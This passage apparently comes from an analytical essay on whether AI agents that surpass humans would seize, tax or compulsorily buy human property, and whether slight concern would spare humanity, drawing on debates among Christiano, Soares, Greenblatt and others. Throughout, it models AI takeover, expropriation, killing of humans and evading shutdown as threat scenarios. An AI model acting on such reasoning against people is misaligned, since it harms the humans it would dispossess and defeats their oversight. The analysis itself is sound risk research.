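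Patience therefore has opposite effects in the two models, discouraging theft in Thompson's and encouraging seizure in Saklakov's. Some researchers have proposed designing AIs to care only about the short term so that they don't seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire because a short-sighted AI would steal everything at once. In Saklakov's model, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would not seize control even if doing so meant giving up only that step's reward and humans had a 50 percent chance of shutting it down at every step.

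The two results are compatible because Thompson's monopolist is already in control and Saklakov's AI is not. Short-sightedness makes an AI less likely to revolt while humans can still shut it down. Once nobody can stop it, workers are safer with a patient AI, which will tax them and leave them something. A patient AI might first end human control and then tax the people whose work it still needed, but it would have no such reason to spare the landowners.

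## Many possible takers, repeated chances and who would defend the owners

Most of these models pit one AI against humanity, so the taker's wealth equals the total wealth of all AIs. An AI-run economy might contain thousands or millions of agents, many of them poor. Each would compare human holdings with its own wealth, and a tiny share of the world's wealth can be a lot to one agent.

### A small share can be a large prize

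Suppose again that total wealth grows from 1 million units to 10 million while human holdings grow from 1,000 to 3,000. This time each AI agent always owns 1,000 units, so the AI economy grows only by adding agents.

| | Date 1 | Date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of all wealth | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Number of AI agents | 999 | 9,997 |
| Human holdings compared with one agent's wealth | equal | three times as large |
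| Largest risk of ruin one agent would accept | 50% | 75% |
| The same, if one agent owned all AI wealth | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The last two rows use the earlier rule, V/(V + W), for a seizure that either succeeds or ruins the taker, but W is now one taker's own wealth. By date 2 the prize has grown from one agent's wealth to three times that amount. An agent with 1,000 units would then accept up to a three-in-four chance of ruin to try to seize it.

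An AI economy might well grow this way, since competition among cheap copies could keep most agents poor, and a newly made agent might own nothing. Such an agent risks almost nothing by stealing unless someone can shut it down.

An agent's poverty reduces only the costs that grow with its wealth. If seizure has a fixed cost of 2,000 units, an agent with 1,000 can't pay it alone. Two such agents could pool everything they have, take the 3,000 and end up with 500 more each. If four shared the cost, each would gain 250. If all 9,997 joined in, each would receive 0.3 units before costs, or 0.03 percent of its wealth, which equals the human share of all wealth. That share is the right measure only when every agent takes part and they split the proceeds in proportion to their wealth. The smallest group able to carry out a seizure has the most to gain per member, so it is the one humans have to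 worry about.

A larger number of agents also makes it more likely that at least one will try. If each of 10,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of seizing human holdings in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do it would be 63 percent. Agents that all ran the same software might decide alike, which could bring the chance down to one in 10,000. But if they did decide to seize the holdings, no agent would be left to stop them.

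Competition could also make agents act sooner. An agent that would rather buy land later, or tax its occupants for years, might seize it now because a rival would otherwise take it first. Thompson assumes something similar in his one-off case.

### Small risks over many generations

Humans would also have to survive the same danger repeatedly. Caplan based his objection to Hanson's forecast about brain emulations, or ems, on this point. *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, and puts the resulting chance at around 40 percent per human year.

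The chance that humans avoid seizure through n generations is 0.995^n. After 100 generations it is about 0.606, so the chance of seizure is 39.4 percent. Caplan's figure therefore implies about 100 generations in a year. That may be too many. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a "kilo-em" runs a thousand times faster than a person and so experiences a thousand years in one human year, which leaves only ten years for each generation.

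| Length of an em generation | Generations in one human year | Chance of seizure in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% |

In Hanson's scenario, ems work for a century or two before they retire, so a century is a reasonable length for a generation. But even at ten generations a year, the chance of seizure over thirty human years is 78 percent.

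The argument depends entirely on the 0.5 percent figure, for which Caplan gives no evidence. He uses it to show how a chance that sounds negligible adds up. To keep the risk below 1 percent over fifty human years, with 100 generations in each year, the chance per generation would have to be below about one in 500,000, which is too small for anyone to measure in advance.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic and said only that he could offer few guarantees. Caplan answered that he wasn't asking for guarantees, but wanted to know whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

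Caplan's and Hanson's estimates were fairly close. After a public debate in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation at 30 percent. Hanson commented under the post that he had meant to say "at most" 30 percent and wasn't sure what he had actually said. A 30 percent risk spread evenly over 100 generations is about 0.36 percent per generation. That figure covers only extermination, so the chance that humans survive but lose their property would be additional.

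The calculation assumes that each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property if every earlier generation left it alone. The chances don't have to be independent. Caplan expects this chance to rise, because within a few generations ems would develop a separate identity and have few social ties to humans. If it rose steadily from 0.5 percent to 1.5 percent over 100 generations, the total risk would be 63 percent.

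The chance of seizure in each generation would fall over time if each peaceful generation were evidence that ems are harmless. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that ems are hostile and have a 5 percent chance of seizure in each generation, and a 90 percent chance that they never seize anything. The first generation's chance is still 0.5 percent. After 100 generations the total is just under 10 percent, because hostile ems would almost certainly have acted by then, and it can never exceed the 10 percent chance that ems are hostile.

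Ems might fit this pattern, since most would be copies of a small number of people and could share much of their character. Caplan thinks employers would choose docile people to copy, and such ems would pose no serious threat even in the long run. He gives the 40 percent figure to criticize Hanson's more human-like ems, not as a forecast.

Other kinds of AI could change more from one generation to the next. Assadi expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align with human wishes but thinks values will drift as developers build new models and copy the popular ones. A long peace with the early models would then be weaker evidence that later ones will be peaceful, and the risk would keep adding up.

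The total risk would also be limited if the yearly chance of seizure fell along with the human share. In the earlier forty-year example, the share eventually falls by about 19 percent a year. If the chance of seizure started at 1 percent a year and fell at the same rate, the total would come to about 5 percent, however long humans kept their property. If it stayed at 1 percent, the total would exceed 50 percent after 69 years. Barnett's argument about the shrinking prize gives a reason to expect the chance to fall, but only if the agents become richer. If the AI economy grows by adding poor agents, human holdings grow every year relative to each possible taker's wealth.

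### Holdings too small to defend

Humans who owned 0.03 percent of everything might have to rely on others for protection. Thompson's rule, that people punish a theft only if they would lose more by letting it pass, applies to owners and the governments acting for them. His result suggests that an outside protector, such as an AI that trades with humans, would have less reason to punish a theft because it would have less at stake, though Thompson doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

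Suppose an attempt at seizure always succeeds and costs the taker C. Punishing the taker costs the protector K, and a fraction b of the owner's loss falls on the protector. Taking a holding worth V pays if V > C, and the protector steps in only if bV > K. A holding is therefore in danger when

C < V < K/b

Suppose stealing a farm costs 2 units and punishing the thief costs 1. If the owners do the punishing themselves, the defender's share of the farm's value, b, is 1, and they will defend any farm worth more than 1 unit. Every farm worth stealing is then also worth defending. But if the protector is an AI that earns a 5 percent fee from the farm, b is 0.05, and it will defend only farms worth more than 20 units. A thief could then profit by stealing a farm worth 3 units, because the AI would not defend it.

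The usual argument that small holdings are safe is that a rich agent has better things to do than steal them. By the same reasoning, a rich protector has better things to do than defend them. This may do no harm if both agents are rich, because nobody tries to take the holdings. Humans are most exposed when the thief is poor and the protector is rich, since the thief then risks little and the protector has more valuable uses for its time.

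In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz endorses Jan Kulveit's argument that as the human share of capital goes to zero, so will the human share of the capacity for violence. Humans' threats would then stop working, and they would lose control of the state. They might need others to protect them, and Kulveit's argument gives no reason why anyone would want to.

If AI agents needed courts and police for their own dealings, extending that protection to humans might still take few extra resources. States today protect people who own almost nothing without checking whether each case is worth the expense.

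But whoever controls the courts decides whose property they protect. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AIs might eventually coordinate to expropriate humans while still respecting each other's property. He expects this if humans are not losing their wealth fast enough, and says it has often happened to groups with little power and much of the wealth. On that reasoning, owning a small share would give humans some protection by making them a less tempting target. The danger would be greatest after humans had lost political control but before their share had shrunk.

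Humans might try to hire a protector. If their holdings are worth 3,000 units and seizure would cost 2,000, a thief could offer the protector at most 1,000 to stand aside. The owners could outbid the thief, but only by giving up about a third of what they own. If the holdings were worth 10,000 to the thief, it could offer up to 8,000, which is more than the owners have. A protector strong enough to keep thieves away could also take the holdings itself.

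Human courts would be too slow to protect the owners. If AI agents ran a thousand times faster than people, a one-day delay in noticing a theft would be equivalent to almost three years for the thief, and a one-week wait for a court ruling would be equivalent to 19 years. In practice, other AIs would have to protect the owners.

### Whether weaker AIs would take the owners' side

Assadi argues that AIs would have a selfish reason to protect humans if they feared losing their own property next. In his interview with Filan, he imagined three kinds of AI, ranging from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest, with humans weaker still. If the stronger AIs took everything from humans, the A AIs would see that they could be next. Filan doubted this because the A AIs would still be doing useful work, so the others could cut out the useless humans and keep the A AIs. Assadi replied that the A AIs would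 one day be useless too, but would still own the property they had saved. They would then be in the humans' position, and would regret having helped establish that the useless can lose everything.

His reply depends on AI continuing to improve after humans have become obsolete. Filan found this plausible, though he thought the improvements might eventually stop. Assadi answered that even then, changes in fashion or in how companies work could make some AIs obsolete. Upgrades are a bigger problem for the argument. An AI that expected to be upgraded would have less to fear, so Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded as well. Filan pointed out that developers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas the human brain was not designed that way.

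AIs could also choose whose property to seize based on whether the owner is human, not on whether the owner is useful. A rule that allowed seizure only from humans would not threaten obsolete AIs. In the passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson accepted that ems don't expect to become human, but he relied on retired ems being vulnerable in similar ways. Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans, since most ways to divide the world into two sides never lead to war. He expects alliances that include both humans and AIs, especially if AIs have legal rights and so no common grievance.

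Even the strongest AIs, with no reason to fear for themselves, might lose by a seizure. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could strike or demand higher wages if they thought their property was no longer safe. Filan imagined the strongest AIs making up 60 percent of the workforce and the weaker ones 40 percent. Suppose that at date 2 the economy earns 3 million units a year and the weaker AIs receive 40 percent of it, or 1.2 million. Raising their wages by a quarter of one percent would cost their employers 3,000 units a year, as much as everything humans own. Humans' small share helps them here, because even slight alarm among the weaker AIs would cost the strongest more than they would gain from the seizure.

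Filan suggested that the strongest AIs could get around this by killing the weaker ones too and running copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers. Assadi answered that small, simple AIs might always be better at repetitive work, in which case the strongest would have to build replacements for the ones they had killed.

The wage argument also assumes that whoever seizes the property bears the whole wage rise caused by the resulting alarm. If 6,000 employers split a rise of 12,000 units a year equally, each would pay 2. An agent that took everything humans own would gain 3,000 units and pay only 2 more a year in wages, while the other employers paid the rest. Those employers would have good reason to punish it together, since a punishment costing 2,000 units would cost each of them about a third of a unit. But no employer would spend 2,000 alone to save 2 a year. Humans would need the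 AIs to have some joint means of enforcement, because otherwise the AIs could all object to a seizure and still let it happen.

The parties to an agreement could together build an AI to enforce it, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. AIs could use one to punish theft, or to enforce a pact to divide up human property and then stop. Such a pact would remove the weaker AIs' reason to object. Assadi thinks that treaty bots could fail because one party might hide a back door in the design, and less capable parties might be unable to inspect it. A weak AI that couldn't inspect the bot would have little reason to believe that humans would be the last to lose their property.

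## Whether slight concern for humans would be enough

Fear of being next, a rise in wages and the losses from fighting are all selfish reasons for an AI to leave human property alone. An AI might also care a little about people. A small human share would then help in a way it does not under the selfish reasons, because the AI would give up so little by sparing humans that even a slight preference for doing so can be enough.

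### How much concern it would take

Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by

U = ln(R) + w × (1 if humans survive, 0 if they do not)

where R is its resources, ln is the natural logarithm and w is the weight it puts on human survival. The logarithm means that every doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, whether it starts with ten units or ten billion. If sparing humans uses up a fraction f of its resources, it spares them when

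ln(R(1 − f)) + w > ln(R)

This simplifies to w > −ln(1 − f), and when f is small the right-hand side is almost exactly f. The agent therefore spares humans if its weight on their survival is larger than the share of its resources it would give up, however wealthy it is.

Any weight can be converted into a length of time spent growing, which is easier to picture. An agent whose wealth rises 30 percent a year adds about 0.26 to ln(R) each year. At that rate, the table gives the growing time for each of the three ways of leaving sunlight for the Earth worked out earlier.

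| What the agent leaves open in its swarm | Share given up, and weight needed | The same in growth |
|---|---|---|
| A hole that moves with the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | a twentieth of a second |
| A narrow ring along the Earth's orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 80 minutes |
| A ring wide enough for the Sun's whole face | 0.007 | 10 days |

An agent that valued all of humanity as much as a twentieth of a second of its own growth would keep the moving hole open. For the narrow ring, it would have to value humanity far more, but as much as an hour and a half of growth would be enough.

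This result depends heavily on the logarithm. Suppose leaving humans their land means giving up a fixed 500 units of wealth. An agent that values the logarithm of its wealth, and gives human survival a weight of 0.001, will leave them the land once it owns more than about 500,000 units. An agent that values every unit equally, and values human survival as much as 100 units, will take the land however rich it becomes. The land's shrinking share of the agent's wealth protects humans only if the agent cares less about each extra unit as it gets richer, or sets aside a fixed fraction of its wealth for weaker creatures.

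Yudkowsky concedes that concern for people would save them if an AI had it. He writes that Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, could spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted to, but that this depends almost entirely on his wanting it and very little on his wealth. Yudkowsky has far less money and could also buy a $77 Lego set if he wanted one.

That is right for someone who does not want the biscuit at all or who wants it badly, but in between, the fortune matters. By the formula above, a person with $100,000 would need a weight of about 1 in 1,300 to part with $77, while Arnault would need less than one in two billion. With a weight between those two figures, Arnault would part with the money and the other person would not. Similarly, the size of the AI economy matters a great deal if AIs give people a weight of one in a million, though not if they care nothing for people.

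### Whether an AI would care even that much

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he thinks a wholly indifferent AI would have a motive to kill people besides wanting their energy. He points out that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent it.

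The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered him under the post. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of what humanity has comes to about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on preserving the environment, helping strangers they mostly don't care about, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Because the gain would be so small, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh it. He also thought that a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on guarding against humans and have almost nothing to fear from them.

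The dispute is therefore about whether an AI would have any such preference. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values altogether. Christiano thinks humans, the one case we can observe, are evidence against this. They put more than a millionth of their resources into the interests of weak creatures that can do nothing for them, even though natural selection was not directed at that result. Anyone confident that an AI's concern would be below one part in a trillion has to be confident that it would care a million times less than the only intelligent species we know does.

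Humans are only one case, which is thin evidence. A sceptic could also say that people are judging all minds by their own peculiarities, and ask whether AIs will be kind only because humans happen to be. Christiano replied that any species would ask whether the powerful AI it built was going to kill it, whereas humans would ask whether AIs will like music only because humans happen to like it.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to many accidents of history, including the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others by imagining oneself in their place. He therefore thinks other processes are unlikely to produce it. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion, because if ten separate things each push a species towards some kindness, another species will probably have had ten pushes of its own. AI developers train their systems to imitate people and to seem kind, which he thinks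 is at least as strong a push.

He did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very clever, and it has had little time to change them since. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so if kindness ever gets in the way of success during training, a clever system has many chances to lose it.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates what would happen to people if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 percent chance that slight concern exists and is enough. After adding other dangers, such as deaths during the takeover itself,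 he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25 percent.

He calls these low-effort notes, and the figures are plainly guesses. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of any such motive at 10 to 15 percent rather than 85, and the chance of concern picked up in training at only 1 percent. With that reader's figure for any such motive, the same calculation gives about 10 percent instead of 70. People who agree on how few resources an AI would need to spare humans can therefore still differ by a factor of seven on the chance that this helps.

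### Caring about something other than people on their land

An AI could care enough about humans to keep them alive but not enough to leave them their property. Greenblatt expects that an AI with an extremely small motive to preserve humans might boil the oceans during its industrial growth while keeping people alive in a shelter, or might scan their brains and run them as software. He estimates that preserving the Earth would use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually reach, and that keeping people only as software might use a trillionth. An AI willing to devote a share between those figures to humans would preserve the people and take everything they owned.

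Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI could care about humans a little without caring enough to keep them alive. Suppose an AI would pay $1 for someone's survival. In an economy that is taking the Earth apart, air, food and a protected place to live would no longer be free, and they could cost far more than $1 per person.

The AI might also want something close to humans rather than humans themselves. Soares doubted that people care about weaker creatures in the way Christiano described. Offered a chance to satisfy the preferences of all fish for $5, he might take it, but not if he could spend the same $5 on fish that grew wiser and learned the meaning of friendship. He would then refuse the original offer because he preferred another use of the money, even though the sum is trivial.

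The formula can include this. If the agent puts a weight v on some other use of the Earth that rules out humans living there, it spares them only when

w > f + v

Suppose w is one in a million, which is over 2,000 times what the moving hole requires. If the agent also has a whim worth two in a million to fill the Earth with improved humans of its own design, it would rather replace the people already here. Sparing them would still take little sunlight, but the agent would also have to give up the replacements, which it values more. Soares makes a similar point about horses. Some survived the arrival of the car because people enjoy having them around, but for humans to survive that way, an AI would have to enjoy them more than whatever it could make from the same matter.

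Christiano answered that kind people don't usually behave like this. If they try to help another creature and find that it hates the help, they try something else. Soares thought the harm could come in smaller steps. An AI might grant wishes that people had not thought through until they ended up somewhere they would never have chosen, much as teenagers with too much power might commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. The exchange changed Soares's view a little, and he came to find it plausible, with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, that an AI would reshape existing people rather than kill them.

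In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka saw a more basic problem, which was that an AI might, on reflection, abandon concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preference", just as most people who stop believing in harvest gods feel no guilt about neglecting them. Greenblatt objected that this implies people, if they thought long enough, would choose to end the human race and use its resources for something better, which he found implausible. Habryka's claim is hard to test, but it seems to me a weaker objection than the one about competing uses, because it requires every form of concern to disappear, while the other requires only one competing wish that is slightly stronger.

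A slight concern for humans would also compete with many other wishes. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault spent $77 on things at random, he would run out of money before he had done three billion of them, and there are far more things to do than that. A commenter on his essay made the same point in the voice of a future AI called GPT-100, which asks why it should keep an Earth for humans when every earlier model that helped to create it could claim one too. Another commenter replied that humans already exist, so an AI has to decide what happens to them, whereas it can ignore all the possible beings it has never met.

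### Haste, rivals and selection

How much an AI would lose by sparing humans depends heavily on how patient it is. Greenblatt thinks the main loss would come from delay, probably of less than a month, while the AI takes care not to ruin the Earth as it builds its industry. That delay would lose the AIs less than a billionth of everything they could reach over billions of years. But an agent that cared about its wealth at a fixed date, and whose wealth grew 30 percent a year until then, would lose about 2 percent of it through a month's delay. To spare humans, it would have to give their survival some 20 million times more weight than a patient AI would.

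Rivalry between AIs has much the same effect. Christiano argued that a few days' delay hardly matters to AIs as a group, but in a war between them, the side that moves a few days sooner may end up with a far larger share of the total. He thought this was the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover, more likely than being killed by an AI that didn't care about people. Every side could have some concern for people and still not act on it, because the delay could put it at a disadvantage.

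Slower competition would be less of a threat. Suppose two groups of AIs would each grow at 30 percent a year if they reinvested all their income, but one gives 1 percent of its income to humans. That group would fall to half the size of the other in about 300 years. If it gave only a billionth, this would take three billion years. Selection would have almost no effect on a preference that small, so an AI that cares faintly about humans and strongly about lasting power should be able to give humans that little and still keep its power.

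### Reward from other powerful agents

An AI with no concern for humans could still spare them to earn a reward from someone else. Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), suggests that if humans build AI that shares their values, their descendants should run convincing simulations of worlds in which an AI has just seized power. They would give ten real planets to each simulated AI that left its humans to live freely on Earth. An AI that took over our world could not rule out being in such a simulation. Sparing the Earth would lose it one planet if the world was real and gain it ten if not, so by simple expected value it should spare the Earth if it thought the chance of being in a simulation was above one in eleven. Matolcsi would give only two planets to an AI that kept people solely as software, so the AI would also have a reason to let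 them live freely on Earth.

Soares has objected that success might be so rare among possible histories that the survivors would not have enough resources to make up for all the failures, and that they might have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi answers that a small number of willing people could provide enough, and volunteers to be one of them. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay compared all such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. Such reasoning works only if powers that would reward mercy to humans are more common than powers that would reward the reverse, by enough to justify the trouble of dealing with them. There is no evidence either way. Others hoped that an AI expecting to meet its equals one day would spare humans as an easy way to show that it keeps faith with those who helped it. But the equals might see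 humans as something like rocks and infer nothing from how the AI had treated them.

### What tests of current models can detect

Experiments on today's models involve weights far larger than any of these. In the vending-machine test, Claude Opus 4.6 never refunded a customer for a chocolate bar. If the bar cost $2, the refund would have been 0.025 percent of the model's final balance, so the model acted as though the customer's interest had a weight below 1 in 4,000. A weight of 1 in 4,000 is still more than 500,000 times what an agent would need to leave a moving hole in its swarm so that sunlight reaches Earth. An AI could therefore fail this test every time and still care enough about humanity to leave the hole.

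Passing the test would not show concern either. GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds and still won, but it may have paid them only because it judged that they were good for business. In the office tasks, the agents that took no shortcuts were following an official procedure, which a model could do without caring about the colleagues whose budget was at stake.

Charging agents for kindness can't reveal whether they give humans a weight of one in two billion, because in a business worth $8,000 the price would have to be less than a thousandth of a cent. A better experiment would make kindness free and check whether agents harm people anyway. An agent that did would seem to have no concern for people, or to dislike them. Sparing people would be very weak evidence of concern, because an indifferent agent might do the same by chance or habit.

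Prompts also make it hard to measure how much weight a model gives to human interests. An order to maximise money or a rule against coercion changes how the model behaves, so the result partly reflects what the prompt's writer wanted. Developers also train chatbots to sound considerate, and a participant in the 2024 discussion doubted that such models have preferences behind their kind behaviour in the way that people do. Even if they do, every model so far has been tested while humans could still switch it off, so the tests may not show how it would act if they couldn't.

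## Land taxes, compulsory purchase and environmental damage

An AI could deprive humans of their property without setting out to seize it. Laws that treat all owners alike can force some of them out, and industry can ruin their land.

### A tax set by the best use of the land

In an online exchange about whether property rights would protect humans, one commenter asked what would happen if the AIs who made the laws were Georgists. Georgists follow the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, who wanted governments to raise their money by taxing land. The commenter's flat had room for several hundred server racks, and a tax based on that use would be far more than its occupant could pay.

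A land value tax is based on what the land would sell for without its buildings, as *Does Georgism Work?* explains. The owners of a cottage and a data centre on identical plots therefore owe the same amount. Suppose a family's plot is worth 200,000 and the tax is 1 percent, or 2,000 a year. If data centre companies bid the price up to 20 million, the family owes 200,000 a year, even though it uses the land as before.

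The family can still sell for 20 million, so at this level of tax it loses its home but becomes rich. A higher tax also reduces what buyers will pay. Suppose a data centre operator would pay 1.2 million a year to rent the bare ground, and investors want a 5 percent return. The selling price is then the rent left after tax, divided by 0.05.

| Share of the rent that goes in tax | Yearly tax | Selling price |
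|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Half | 600,000 | 12 million |
| 90% | 1,080,000 | 2.4 million |
| 99% | 1,188,000 | 240,000 |
| 100% | 1,200,000 | 0 |

At a tax rate of 99 percent, the family could sell the plot for slightly more than it was worth before the data centres came. But a similar plot bought with that money would have the same tax bill, so the family would have to find land that no AI wanted. A tax this high effectively seizes the land through a change of law.

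A government could let owners postpone the 1 percent tax until they sold. If the price stayed at 20 million and the unpaid tax grew at 5 percent interest, the family could stay for about 37 years before it owed as much as the plot was worth.

A small human share offers little protection against a land tax, because a single law can tax all land and applying it to human plots adds almost nothing to the cost. Growiec and colleagues discuss land and energy taxes as ways for human governments to share out the gains from AI. A government of AIs might also want a land tax, for reasons unrelated to humans. Owners cannot move land abroad, and its supply is more or less fixed, so taxing it does little harm to the economy.

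The result would also depend on who received the money. The commenter pictured 8 billion humans among 8 trillion AIs. If the government paid every human and AI an equal dividend, humans would together get about 0.1% of the revenue.

The commenter thought the AIs might go further and set taxes on land, or even on atoms, so high that humans died out. Another participant replied that others could then do the same to the AIs responsible. Assadi makes this argument about violent expropriation, and it seems weaker for a tax. An AI that uses its land productively can pay the tax, and an obsolete AI might sell its land and run on a small computer somewhere cheap. Humans can't reduce their bodies' needs in the same way, so the precedent would threaten most AIs less.

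### Whether shares would pay the tax

The participant who defended property rights also thought that humans could buy index funds, which hold shares in many companies. The funds would rise in value with the economy, while land taxes would rise more slowly unless land became especially scarce.

Suppose a family sells shares only to pay its 1 percent annual land tax, and has no other money for the tax. If land and shares both rise by 30 percent a year, each year's tax uses up shares worth 1 percent of the plot. Shares worth as much as the plot would last a century, and shares worth a tenth as much would last ten years. If land rose by only 20 percent a year while shares still rose by 30 percent, shares worth 12 percent of the plot would pay the tax forever. The reply is right about families with a reasonable amount in shares, provided that land rises more slowly than shares or the tax stays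 low.

It does not help people who own a home but no shares. If AI has taken their jobs, they have no wages either. At 1 percent they could sell the home and live well on the proceeds, but at 99 percent they would be ruined. Tenants would pay higher rents and have nothing to sell. Since a small minority owns most company shares, many people would be in one of these two groups.

*World funds*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a land tax. It assumes that everyone strictly respects property rights while AIs or uploaded human minds make workers obsolete, and predicts vast wealth for some investors and "penury for the rest".

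### Forced sale at a fair price

Compulsory purchase, which Americans call eminent domain, allows a government to take land for a public purpose without the owner's consent if it pays compensation, usually the market value.

The small relative value of human holdings makes compulsory purchase easier. In the earlier example, the agent could easily afford the 3,000 units that human holdings were worth, but owners could demand many times that for land it urgently needed. Compulsory purchase would limit the payment to 3,000. An agent with influence over a government might therefore prefer it to negotiation or theft, especially since paying the owners would be less likely than theft to alarm other AIs.

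Whether the price is fair depends on how the government values the land. A farm may be worth 200,000 the day before someone announces a data centre and 20 million the day after. English and American courts generally ignore any rise in value that the project caused, so the farmer might get 200,000 while neighbouring land sells for a hundred times as much. The payment could follow the rules and still leave the farmer unable to buy another farm nearby.

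### Outbid for food and energy

Even full payment keeps people alive only if it can still buy food. At the 1 percent crop efficiency assumed earlier, growing a person's 100 watts of food energy requires about 56 square metres of ground with average sunlight. Solar panels on the same ground would generate about 2,000 watts of electricity, or 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

A landowner would rent to whoever paid more, so the price of food would have to cover what the electricity from solar panels on the same land would be worth, after paying for the panels. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, this comes to $1,750 a person each year. If AI agents found such profitable uses for electricity that they would pay a dollar, it would be $17,500. Compensation of $200,000, invested at 5 percent, would bring in $10,000 a year, enough for five people at the lower price but not enough for one at the higher price.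 Better technology could reduce the cost per person. For example, if factories could turn electricity into food at 20 percent efficiency, a person would need 500 watts instead of 2,000.

Before the industrial age, land limited human incomes. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes how population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive, while land was the most valuable thing to own. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz think AI could bring these conditions back, with machines multiplying instead of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises their concern that competition from AIs could make basic necessities unaffordable and leave humans too weak to defend their property rights.

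In this account, people do well at first, because the machines mostly compete for things that people hardly use, such as silicon, and make other goods cheaper. As the machines multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy, and human incomes buy less and less of both. The human population could fall even without starvation, since many people might decide they could not afford to raise children.

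Work would be a poor defence. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages would settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose a computer drawing 500 watts could do a person's job. Eight hours' work would then earn the price of 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity plus the rent of the computer, which would probably fall as machines built more computers. On the assumptions above, a day's food would cost the same as 48 kilowatt-hours. Cheaper electricity would not close the gap, because it would lower wages as well as food prices.

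The timing is much less clear. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling that low within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years, and describes these odds as a guess. It predicts that land and energy will become the main limits on growth once technical progress slows. Growiec and colleagues cite work showing that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of all income, that this share has hardly changed historically, and that it might take a long time to rise much.

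When humans have to bid against AIs for resources, a small share of wealth limits what they can buy. If humans held 0.03 percent of all wealth and everyone spent the same fraction of their wealth on the sunlight that reaches the Earth, humans would get 0.03 percent of the light, but growing enough crops to feed them all would take about 0.05 percent. If humans spent ten times as large a fraction of their wealth on sunlight as the AIs did, they would get about 0.3 percent.

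Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a kind of reservation, in which humans could keep using the scarce land they start with, however expensive it became, as long as the law stopped them from selling it. Otherwise, many would probably sell, because people may be less patient than AIs and the AIs could earn more from the land. Humans would also need permanent rights to a supply of energy, or an income that rose with the price of land and energy. The reservation would have to be exempt from any land tax, and the AIs would have to keep respecting it. Humans' small needs would help, since the AIs would give up very little by setting aside a few hundredths of a percent of the Earth's sunlight.

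### Damage that nobody intends

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much this would warm a planet whose energy use kept growing. The planet heats up until it radiates away as much energy as it receives. If machines add Q watts of heat for every square metre of the surface, the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/(0.7S))^(1/4) − 1]

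where T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature, about 288 kelvin or 15°C, and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre. The 0.7 is the fraction of that light the Earth absorbs.

Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, which is negligible beside the warming from greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6 degrees could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12 degrees could make large regions uninhabitable for humans. At about 42 degrees, the planet could begin to lose its oceans. The table applies their formula to energy use that grows from today's level at 2 percent a year, roughly the average since 1800, and at 30 percent, the rate used in earlier examples.

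| Warming | Heat needed (watts per square metre) | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 20 | 315 | 24 |
| 12 degrees | 42 | 352 | 27 |
| 42 degrees | 172 | 423 | 32 |

The formula probably understates the warming, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere. It gives 0.36 degrees for the United States and western Europe in 2100, while a detailed climate simulation gave between 0.44 and 0.54.

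The table assumes that the energy comes from fuels such as uranium or deuterium. Solar power adds less heat, but dark panels absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 degrees. The real figure would be lower, because clouds reflect much of the light before it reaches the ground. A more immediate problem for people is that crops would not grow in the dark under the panels. A Dyson swarm could also shade the whole planet unless its owners left a gap.

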